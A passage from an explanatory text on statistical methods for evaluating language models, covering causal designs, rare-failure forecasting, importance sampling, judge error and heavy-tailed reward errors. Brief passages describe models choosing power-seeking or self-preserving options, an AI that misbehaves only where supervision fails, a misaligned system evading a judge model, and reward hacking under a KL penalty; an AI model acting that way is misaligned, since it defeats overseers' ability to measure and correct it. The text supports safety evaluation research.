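The other 20 points of the batch's improvement came from learning that improved the model on all texts. Comparing only the two later values would give an effect of 30, because the batch happened to be 10 points easier from the start.

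This design requires parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model would have improved as much on it as on the held-out texts. It also requires that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is a safe assumption here. Parallel trends are plausible for the Pythia models in this study because their developers shuffled the training texts, so early and late batches should be alike. Another copy of the same text later in training would violate the parallel trends assumption, so the researchers reduced this risk by using models trained on data with duplicates removed.

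The study tracked 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints, for models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest had no detectable lasting memorisation. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was strongest for the latest batches and no longer detectable for many earlier ones. Results from a model with 410 million parameters predicted memorisation in the largest model, which would let a developer estimate it before paying for the larger run.

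Lesci and colleagues suggest that texts a model shouldn't memorise be placed early in training. They suspect that memorisation of late batches persists because the learning rate falls, so later updates overwrite less. However, the learning rate in these runs followed a fixed schedule, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of a batch's position. The results are also averages over many texts, so a batch with no detectable effect could still contain an email that the model can recite.

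### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

Regression discontinuity suits a treatment that depends on a threshold. Many tokenisers, which split text into tokens, build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of adjacent pieces and stop at a preset size, such as 32,000. The model reads "hello" as one token if it enters the vocabulary before the cutoff, and otherwise as two, such as "he" and "llo".

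To find out whether this changes the probability a model gives to "hello", it's no use comparing all the words in the vocabulary with all the others, because the former are usually far more common. But a word that entered at position 31,990 should hardly differ from one that would have entered at 32,010. If $Y$ is the average log-probability of a word's characters, $k$ is its position and $K$ is the cutoff, the effect is the jump in $Y$ at the cutoff:

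$$\psi = \lim_{k \to K^-} E[Y \mid k] - \lim_{k \to K^+} E[Y \mid k]$$

The continuity assumption is that the average of $Y$ would change smoothly as $k$ passes $K$ if the vocabulary made no difference. Whoever set the cutoff must not have chosen it because of the words near it. A round number fixed in advance meets this condition.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, trained their own models and tokenisers, because developers rarely publish which words would have entered the vocabulary next. They fitted a line, with a jump at the cutoff, to the 5,000 or so words and word pieces around it. In a model with 57 million parameters, the log-probability of a word's characters was −7.72 just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 just outside. The difference of 2.88 means that entering the vocabulary made the characters more than 17 times as probable. In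 a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, a factor of 2.7. A model that had learned the language perfectly would give the same probability whether or not the word was in the vocabulary.

The choice of window matters because a narrow window contains few words, while a wide one makes the estimate depend more on the fitted line. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 words on each side of the cutoff but stabilised at about 1,000, and more flexible curves gave similar results. Strictly, the estimate applies only to words near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues think it may extend further because the trend on each side was almost flat, but very common words could still behave differently.

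The design could also suit safety systems. If a service blocks every request with a risk score above 0.8, its developer could compare what users do after requests scoring 0.79 with what they do after requests scoring 0.81. The comparison would fail if users reworded their requests until they scored below the threshold, since the users just below it would then be unusually persistent.

### Training a model on past outcomes

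Confounding can mislead an evaluator, and a model trained on logged outcomes can also learn a confounded association and act on it.

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, demonstrated confounding with answers from Academia Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers to questions. Answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays, probably because of traffic rather than quality, since questions follow the same weekly pattern in scores and views. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, which made the weekday a common cause of the phrase and the score.

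The original model used the word "Happy" in 1.1% of its answers. This rose to 13.7% after training to imitate the site's answers, close to the one-seventh expected from the data, and to 21.2% after training to prefer higher-scoring answers. Preference training had increased the use of a greeting that didn't improve the answers. Because Loghmani planted the greeting, the experiment shows that preference training can have this effect, but not how often it does with real data.

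The DeconfoundLM method removes the effect of known confounders from the reward before training. In simulations, it recovered causal relationships better than methods that ignored the confounders or included them naively.

Another of his examples, a model that writes titles for holiday rentals, helps to explain why such a correction is needed. Suppose that half the listings are cheap and half are luxurious, that guests book 60% of the cheap ones and 20% of the others, and that the word "affordable" appears in 90% of cheap titles and 10% of luxury ones (the numbers are invented). Even if the word has no effect, titles that contain it have a booking rate of

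$$0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 56\%$$

while the rest have a rate of 24%. A model that learns from these rates may describe a luxury villa as affordable. Subtracting the average for each price group from the outcomes removes the gap.

That subtraction removes too much if the word has an effect. If "affordable" raises bookings by 10 percentage points in both groups, the average for cheap listings already includes most of the gain, because most cheap titles contain the word. Comparing the corrected outcomes then gives an estimate of only 3.6 points.

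Double machine learning, which *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* recommends for many such problems, avoids this by predicting the treatment as well as the outcome. Let $A$ be 1 if a title contains the word, $Y$ the outcome and $X$ the background variables. The researcher trains one model $\hat{m}$ to predict $A$ from $X$ and another, $\hat{g}$, to predict $Y$ from $X$, then relates what is left over:

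$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i (A_i - \hat{m}(X_i))(Y_i - \hat{g}(X_i))}{\sum_i (A_i - \hat{m}(X_i))^2}$$

In the rental example, $\hat{m}$ is 0.9 for cheap listings and 0.1 for luxury ones, and the formula gives the correct 10 points. The two predictions can come from any flexible model, so $X$ can include whole texts and conversation histories.

None of these corrections helps with a confounder missing from the log, such as an owner's diligence, which could improve both the title and the home. A few randomised experiments can reveal the errors such a confounder causes. Loghmani used headlines that the news site Upworthy had tested on randomly chosen readers. To imitate ordinary logs, he kept only one headline from each training test, then checked the resulting models against the full results of other tests.

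### How strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be

Without an experiment, a researcher can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to overturn her result. Suppose someone cites the 7-point lead that newer models had on MMLU before the extra fine-tuning as proof that training methods improved after November 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues controlled for computation, but not for the developer's budget for cleaning data, which might influence both when a developer releases its models and how accurate they are.

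Let $\gamma$ be the number of points that a large budget adds to accuracy, and let $\delta$ be the share of newer models with such a budget minus the share of older ones, at equal computation. If the effects add up, the estimated lead is

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta + \gamma\delta$$

where $\theta$ is the true effect of the newer methods. The budget explains the whole lead if $\gamma\delta = 7$:

| Difference in share of large budgets ($\delta$) | Effect on accuracy needed ($\gamma$) |
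|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 35 points |
| 50 percentage points | 14 points |
| 80 percentage points | 8.75 points |

In the fine-tuning experiment, intensive practice at the test task raised older models' MMLU accuracy by slightly more than 7 points. A budget effect of that size could explain the lead only if nearly all newer models came from developers with large budgets and hardly any older ones did. One modest confounder is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but several together could. For example, if three differences each added 5 points and were each 50 percentage points more common among newer models, they would produce a lead of 7.5 points.

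The same formula applies to the finding that the lead vanished after equal fine-tuning. If the older models more often came from developers with large budgets, with $\delta$ = −0.5 and $\gamma$ = 6, a true advantage of 3 points for the newer methods would be estimated as zero.

The researcher has to justify her values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ from other evidence, and little such evidence is available for language models. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* describes adapting sensitivity analysis to language model evaluation as a largely open problem.

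## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries and sees no failures. If the model failed on 0.3% of queries, she would get this result about 5% of the time ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$), so she can be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.3%. At that rate or below, a service with a million queries a day could have anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures a day.

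A tester can estimate how often a model fails, even when the failures are too rare to appear in a test, without running a much larger test. One option is to measure how close each query came to producing a failure, then use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the queries that came closest. Another is to sample in a way that makes failures common, then correct the estimate for the altered sampling.

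### Two limit theorems

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values has a roughly normal distribution, almost regardless of the distribution the values came from. A similar theorem covers the largest value. Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that, after suitable shifting and rescaling, the distribution of $M_n$ settles into a fixed shape as $n$ grows. Apart from its location and scale, that shape must then be

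$$G(x) = \exp\left(-(1 + \xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right)$$

for some number $\xi$, the tail index. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$, the Gumbel distribution, which also supplies the noise in the Gumbel-max sampler. Statisticians call this result the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem. It doesn't guarantee that the maximum settles down at all. For most familiar continuous distributions it does, but for some distributions of counts, such as the Poisson, it doesn't.

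A maximum uses only one value from each sample. In the 1970s, Pickands, and separately Balkema and de Haan, proved a companion theorem about all the values above a high threshold $u$. The exceedance is the amount by which a value $X$ passes $u$. Under the same condition as before, and with the same $\xi$, the chance that an exceedance is larger than $y$ is approximately

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

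once $u$ is high enough. This is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which $\sigma$ is a positive scale that depends on the threshold. At $\xi = 0$ it becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. The sign of $\xi$ determines the kind of tail, as these values for $\sigma = 1$ illustrate:

| Kind of tail | Exceedance above 2 | Above 4 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded ($\xi = -0.2$) | 7.8% | 0.03% | 0 |
| Exponential-like ($\xi = 0$) | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.005% |
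| Heavy ($\xi = 0.5$) | 25% | 11% | 2.8% |

If the index $\xi$ is negative, no value can exceed $u$ by more than $\sigma/|\xi|$, which is 5 here. The normal distribution has an index of zero, and insurance losses often have a positive one.

The formula lets a researcher estimate how often values larger than any in her data will occur. If 1% of her values pass $u$, the share that passes $u + 10$ is 1% of the last column, or about 1 in 2.2 million for the exponential-like tail and 1 in 3,600 for the heavy one. The two tails differ by less than a factor of two at $u + 2$ but by a factor of about 600 at $u + 10$, so a mistake about the shape matters more the further she extrapolates.

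### From near misses to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied this theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still comply on the thousandth try, so they measured each query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. Queries with $p$ = 0.01 and $p$ = 0.000001 will usually both pass a single trial, but the first is 10,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour.

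Elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1, and most are tiny. Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score that can take any value and rises with $p$:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They then assume that the scores have a tail index of zero. The exceedances are then exponential, so if $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, its logarithm is a straight line in the tail:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

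where $a$ is negative. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the distribution that the model will face after release.
2. Estimate $p$ for each query and compute its score.
3. Rank the scores. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score has an estimated $S$ of 1/1,000, the next 2/1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to $\log S$ against $\psi$ by least squares, using only the ten highest scores.
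5. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, find the score at which the line reaches $\log(1/n)$, and convert it back with $p = \exp(-e^{-\psi})$.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the score and so multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is 0.001 for the 1-in-100 query (the one that only 1% of queries exceed) and 0.01 for the 1-in-1,000 query. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and each further tenfold increase should again reduce it by a third. The last two columns give the forecast if $p$ for the 1-in-1,000 query had been 0.005 instead.

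| Query | $-\log p$ | $p$ | $-\log p$ (alternative) | $p$ (alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 5.30 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 | 4.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | 3.12 | 0.04 |

Halving one input cuts the forecast to about a third, and an error of that size is easy to make. If a researcher samples 500 responses to the 1-in-1,000 query and sees five failures, her 95% interval for $p$ is about 0.003 to 0.023, which gives forecasts of about 0.02 to 0.3 for the 1-in-100,000 query. Fitting a line to ten points reduces this noise, but Jones and colleagues still list sensitivity to the particular evaluation set as a limitation.

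The forecast also depends on the assumed tail index. With the first pair of inputs, changing the index of the scores from 0 to 0.1 raises the forecast from 0.13 to 0.23, while changing it to −0.1 lowers the forecast to 0.08. The theorem for maxima allows all three values. Jones and colleagues argue for zero by analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which a model's loss falls as a power of the amount of computation. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a bit like optimising for longer. The analogy makes a zero index plausible, but the accuracy of the forecasts is a better argument for it.

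### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest $p$ among $n$ queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose $p$ passes a threshold, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 100,000 queries and $p$ = 0.00001 for each, it is 63%.

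Their main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. For four Claude models, they used samples of at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they usually defined the behaviour as one fixed sentence, whose probability they could compute without sampling any responses. They compared their method, which models only the highest scores, with a log-normal fit, which models all the scores as normally distributed.

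For worst-query risk, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. If the 1.7 average and the share within a factor of ten describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, even if all the others were off by the full factor of ten.

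In their introduction, Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten. They don't say which of the three risk measures this figure describes, so it shouldn't replace the 72% as the result for worst-query risk.

The extreme-value method's advantage over the log-normal fit depended on sample size. With 100 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000, the two methods did about equally well, with average errors of 2.15 orders of magnitude for the extreme-value method and 2.10 for the log-normal fit. With 1,000 queries, the errors were 1.29 and 2.03, respectively.

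The gap was much wider for behaviour frequency. The target was the probability of a key word in the fixed sentence, and the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal fit. The invented example helps to explain why, because it shows how a moderate error in the height of the tail can become a large error in how many queries pass a fixed level. Its two forecasts for the 1-in-100,000 query, 0.13 and 0.04, differ by a factor of three, but about one query in 51,000 has a $p$ above 0.1 on the first line, compared with only one in 1.4 million on the second.

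For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, against 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

The probability of one sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of any harmful answer, because the same information can be worded in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 orders of magnitude when using the highest $p$ in the evaluation set. These forecasts extrapolated less far, to at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were higher, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

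They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. On questions where no system prompt in the evaluation set pushed the probability of that choice above 0.5, the forecast was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal fit. The gain is modest, but these are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

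None of these tests went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require a billion queries. The tests also drew the queries before and after release from the same distribution, whereas real users may change what they ask once they learn how the model responds. The fitted line would then no longer describe their queries.

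### Rare queries and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few queries cause it, or because any given query causes it only occasionally. For example, two models might each fail on 1 in 10,000 queries overall. Model A fails with probability $p$ = 0.0001 on every query. Model B has $p$ = 1 for one query in 10,000 and $p$ = 0 for the rest. A test that puts each query to the model only once can't distinguish them, however many queries it includes.

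If a user sends model A the same request 10,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, whichever request it is. Repeating a request to model B makes no difference, because a bad query fails on the first attempt and other queries never fail. A developer could fix model B by blocking the bad queries, but this would not help with model A.

Jones and colleagues cover both kinds of rarity, because $p$ measures randomness in the responses and the fitted line describes how $p$ varies between queries. Direct estimates usually cover only one. An estimate for a fixed query doesn't show how common such queries are, and an estimate over many queries with the randomness switched off misses the failures of a model like A.

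### Importance sampling for one query

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by sampling from a distribution in which it is common and reweighting the results. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the model under test gives response $x$ to a query, and let $Q(x)$ be the probability that a second model, called the proposal, gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if not. The researcher draws $k$ responses from the proposal and computes

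$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the model under test fails with probability 0.0001. A tester who draws 500 ordinary samples has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. If she instead draws 500 samples from a proposal distribution that makes each failing response 5,000 times as likely, about 250 of them will be failures. She weights each failure by 1/5,000 to correct for the oversampling, so her estimate is $250/5{,}000/500 = 0.0001$.

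The estimator is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failing response that the original model can. But unbiased means correct on average over many runs, and a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose the model has a second kind of failure, also with probability 0.0001, which the proposal produces only once in 100,000 responses. Each such response has a weight of 10. In 99.5% of runs, none of the 500 samples will contain this failure, and the estimate will be about 0.0001, half the true total. Nearly all the other runs will contain exactly one, which adds $10/500 = 0.02$ and makes the estimate about 100 times too high. A researcher who gets 0.0001 five times in a row may think her estimate is stable, although it has missed half the risk each time.

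In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this estimator on five open models and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Most of these models had looked safe in ordinary testing. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

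They report that importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The reduction was larger for rarer behaviours. When they measured sycophancy and made-up facts instead of harm, importance sampling helped more with sycophancy, which was the rarer of the two.

The comparison with brute force is convincing for failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or more, but weak near 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 ordinary samples contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out the queries for which brute force found no failures. The remaining queries with that true probability have an average of 1.6 failures instead of 1, so brute force overestimates their failure probability on average. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the brute-force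 figures are less reliable for very low probabilities. Some of their own estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which no feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm.

Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. A developer assessing a whole topic therefore needs estimates for many wordings.

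To get from single queries to a whole population, they used the distribution of $\hat{p}$ across an evaluation set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with a probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 99% of evaluation queries fall below the threshold, at least one of 200 new queries will exceed it with probability $1 - 0.99^{200} = 87\%$. The formula requires no assumption about the tail, but it can't extrapolate beyond the data, since it gives zero for any $\tau$ above the highest value in the evaluation set. Predictions from 30% of 7,725 paraphrased queries agreed well with the other 70%. This was an easier test than those of Jones and colleagues, because the new set was only a little more than twice as large as the old one. A random split would also put paraphrases of the same request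 in both sets.

Importance sampling requires the probability of each response under both the model being tested and the proposal model. Building the proposal model also requires access to the tested model's weights, so outside researchers can't use this method on most commercial models.

### Importance sampling over queries

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how rare an output is across random inputs. The model always chooses its most likely next token, and the paper estimates how often that token would be one particular word or symbol. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that rare inputs matter because an AI system that intends to subvert human supervision might misbehave only in the few situations where supervision would fail. An ordinary benchmark is unlikely to include those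 situations.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, small enough that they could find each token's true probability by running the model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Even the "true" values are noisy for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

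Two of the methods used importance sampling, with inputs chosen to make the target token more likely. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to search for such inputs. It splits each activation into two parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent.

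Wu and Hilton explain why it could be valuable to estimate the probability of an output without searching for inputs that produce it. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The same might be true of a dangerous behaviour with a well-hidden trigger.

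In their tests, both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which in turn beat ordinary sampling. The ranking depended partly on the scoring. They scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \log\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7 on this scale, while one ten times too high receives only 1.4. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve they had fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

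In practice, a developer has no true probabilities to fit such a curve to. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same models without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced those tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the method's assumption that the two parts of the decomposition are independent, since they are uncorrelated but may still depend on each other.

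They also proposed a method that searches among activations instead of inputs. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Which estimator is better therefore depends on how much worse a developer considers missing a failure than raising a false alarm.

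### Reaching a rare event in stages

A researcher without access to a model's internals can break a rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this with a system called RARETRAP. It uses subset simulation, a technique from engineering, rather than importance sampling. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

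$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Suppose the event is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. RARETRAP begins with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest answers. It makes small random changes to those prompts until it has 1,000 again, rejecting any change that makes the answer shorter than the shortest of the 100 answers. Then it repeats this with a higher cut-off. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

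For one Nemotron model with 9 billion parameters, the cut-offs were 637 and then 1,267 tokens. About 93% of the third set of prompts led to answers of 20,000 tokens or more, which gives an estimated probability of $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.93 = 0.0093$. This took 2,800 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would also have been adequate at that probability, but it needs ten times as many runs when the event is ten times rarer, while subset simulation needs only about 900 more.

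Eshra and colleagues needed only the prompts and responses, so they could also test commercial models. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, would reach 20,000 tokens on about 1 in 3,000 of their prompts, and that GPT-5.4 at its highest effort would do so on about 1 in 76. Unlike the open models in the study, these two sampled their responses at random, so the estimates reflect both how rare such prompts are and how rarely the same prompt produces such a long response.

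The method requires a measure of severity with intermediate values, such as answer length, where an answer of 1,267 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000. If a behaviour is either present or absent, there may be no intermediate results to build on.

A figure of 1 in 3,000 is also meaningful only for a particular distribution of prompts. RARETRAP's prompts are strings of 40 tokens drawn at random with the help of a second language model, and people don't write such strings. When Eshra and colleagues used the Nemotron model itself to generate the prompts, its estimated probability rose from 0.0093 to 0.545. They say their figures are for comparing models under a common distribution, not for predicting how often a behaviour will occur after release. They also checked four of their settings against ordinary sampling. The results agreed closely, and they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities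 that this check covered.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

To count failures, a researcher has to recognise them, and with thousands of responses she usually leaves this to another language model. Suppose that this judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, and that its errors are independent. If a model never answers a certain query harmfully, the chance that the judge flags at least one of 10,000 responses is still

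$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe responses, the error would be negligible in an ordinary benchmark. But a researcher who samples 10,000 responses per query and counts the queries with at least one flagged response would report 63% of safe queries as unsafe.

This matters for the counts that Angell and colleagues obtained from 10,000 samples per request. OLMo-3-7B had the lowest, with at least one flagged answer for 17.9% of requests. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 50,000 harmless answers would produce about that figure even if the model never gave a harmful one. But the same judge assessed all five models, so if its error rate were the same for each, false alarms could explain at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate may well differ, though, because some models' refusals contain more text that a judge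 could mistake for help.

Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer. If the true probability of harm is 1 in 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones, the estimate will tend towards

$$0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.0001 \approx 0.00011$$

which is 11 times too high. Single runs can be further off. In the earlier example, where half of the proposal's responses were failures, the harmless ones have an average weight of about 2. One false alarm among 500 responses therefore adds about $2/500 = 0.004$ to the estimate, 40 times the true value of 0.0001. Comparing the result with brute force won't expose the bias if both use the same judge.

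False alarms can even make a model look safer in a forecast of the tail. Suppose the 1-in-100 query has a true $p$ of 0.00001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has a true $p$ of 0.001. The straight line through them then gives 0.083 for the 1-in-100,000 query. If the judge's false alarms add 0.0001 to both values, the lower one rises elevenfold and the higher one by only a tenth. This makes the line less steep, and the forecast falls to 0.022.

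Most of the studies avoid the problem by counting something that a program can recognise:

| Study | What varies | What counts as the event | How the researchers recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries and responses | A fixed sentence or key word | The model's own probabilities, or a text search |
| Wu and Hilton | Queries | One particular next token | Exact match |
| Angell and colleagues | Responses | A harmful, sycophantic or invented answer | A judge model |
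| Eshra and colleagues | Queries, and responses for commercial models | A very long or repetitive answer | A count of tokens or repeated phrases |

Exact rules can also misclassify outputs. A rule that looks for a fixed sentence misses the same information in any other wording, and one that looks for a key word can count a refusal. Wu and Hilton suggest that a judge model's verdict could define more complicated events, such as a model writing faulty code, but this would reintroduce judge error. They also consider searching a very wide range of inputs for any that lead to catastrophic behaviour, and note that the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident. Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation but don't correct for it.

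Correcting statistically for a judge's false alarms would take a lot of human checking. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless answers and find that the judge had flagged none of them. Reading the flagged answers takes much less work. In 10,000 ordinary samples from a safe query, a judge with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 flags about one. Importance sampling produces many more flags, but the researcher can start with the answers that have the largest weights, because they contribute most to the estimate.

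Reading only the flagged answers won't reveal the failures the judge missed. If it misses 30% of them at random, the estimate is 30% too low, which hardly matters when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten. But Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that evade the judge. In that case the misses aren't random, and the estimate could be close to zero however many responses the researcher samples.

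## Checking a claim about the shape of a tail

Two models with the same average score can have very different worst cases. In an invented example, an automated scorer rates the toxicity of two models' answers, and the scores follow the same distribution up to a threshold that 10% of answers pass. The exceedances, the amounts by which scores pass the threshold, average 1 for both models. The models therefore have the same mean score and the same average over their worst tenth of answers. But if the first model has an exponential-like tail (ξ = 0, σ = 1) and the second a heavy one (ξ = 0.5, σ = 0.5), about one exceedance in 22,000 is larger than 10 for the first model, compared with one in 121 for the second. To detect this difference, a researcher has to estimate the tail index ξ from a small number of high scores, which can easily give a convincing but wrong answer.

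### Heavy-tailed errors in a reward

The shape of a tail can also determine whether a common safeguard in training works. Developers often train a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model has learned from people's judgements and makes mistakes, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training then aims to maximise

$$E[U] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

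where $U$ is the reward, $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ under the trained and the original model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the trained model favours answers that the original rarely gave.

Let the reward be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is an answer's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean. For any target reward, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some model then reaches the target while staying within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true value has a light tail, that model's answers are hardly better than the original's.

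The proof constructs such a model. It picks a high reward $t$ and raises the probability of answers above $t$ to $c/t$, which raises the average reward by about $c$ or more. If $S(t)$ is the original model's share of answers above $t$, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{S(t)}$$

Let $c = 10$. With a heavy tail, such as $S(t) = 1/t^3$, the divergence is 0.16 at $t$ = 1,000 and 0.0025 at $t$ = 100,000. With an exponential tail, $S(t) = e^{-t}$, the divergence is near 10 at both values, so the higher reward always requires some divergence.

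The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow during ordinary training. They consider the failure more plausible if a developer holds the divergence at a fixed value, because making rare errors more extreme then raises the reward without increasing the divergence.

They also proved that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the average true value as high as the developer likes. But independence seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling value. Selecting for ever higher reward then mostly selects answers with large errors, so the true value stays middling even though neither tail is heavy.

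To see which case applies to real reward models, they examined a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's rewards looked approximately normal on 30,000 strings of random tokens, as did Starling's on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

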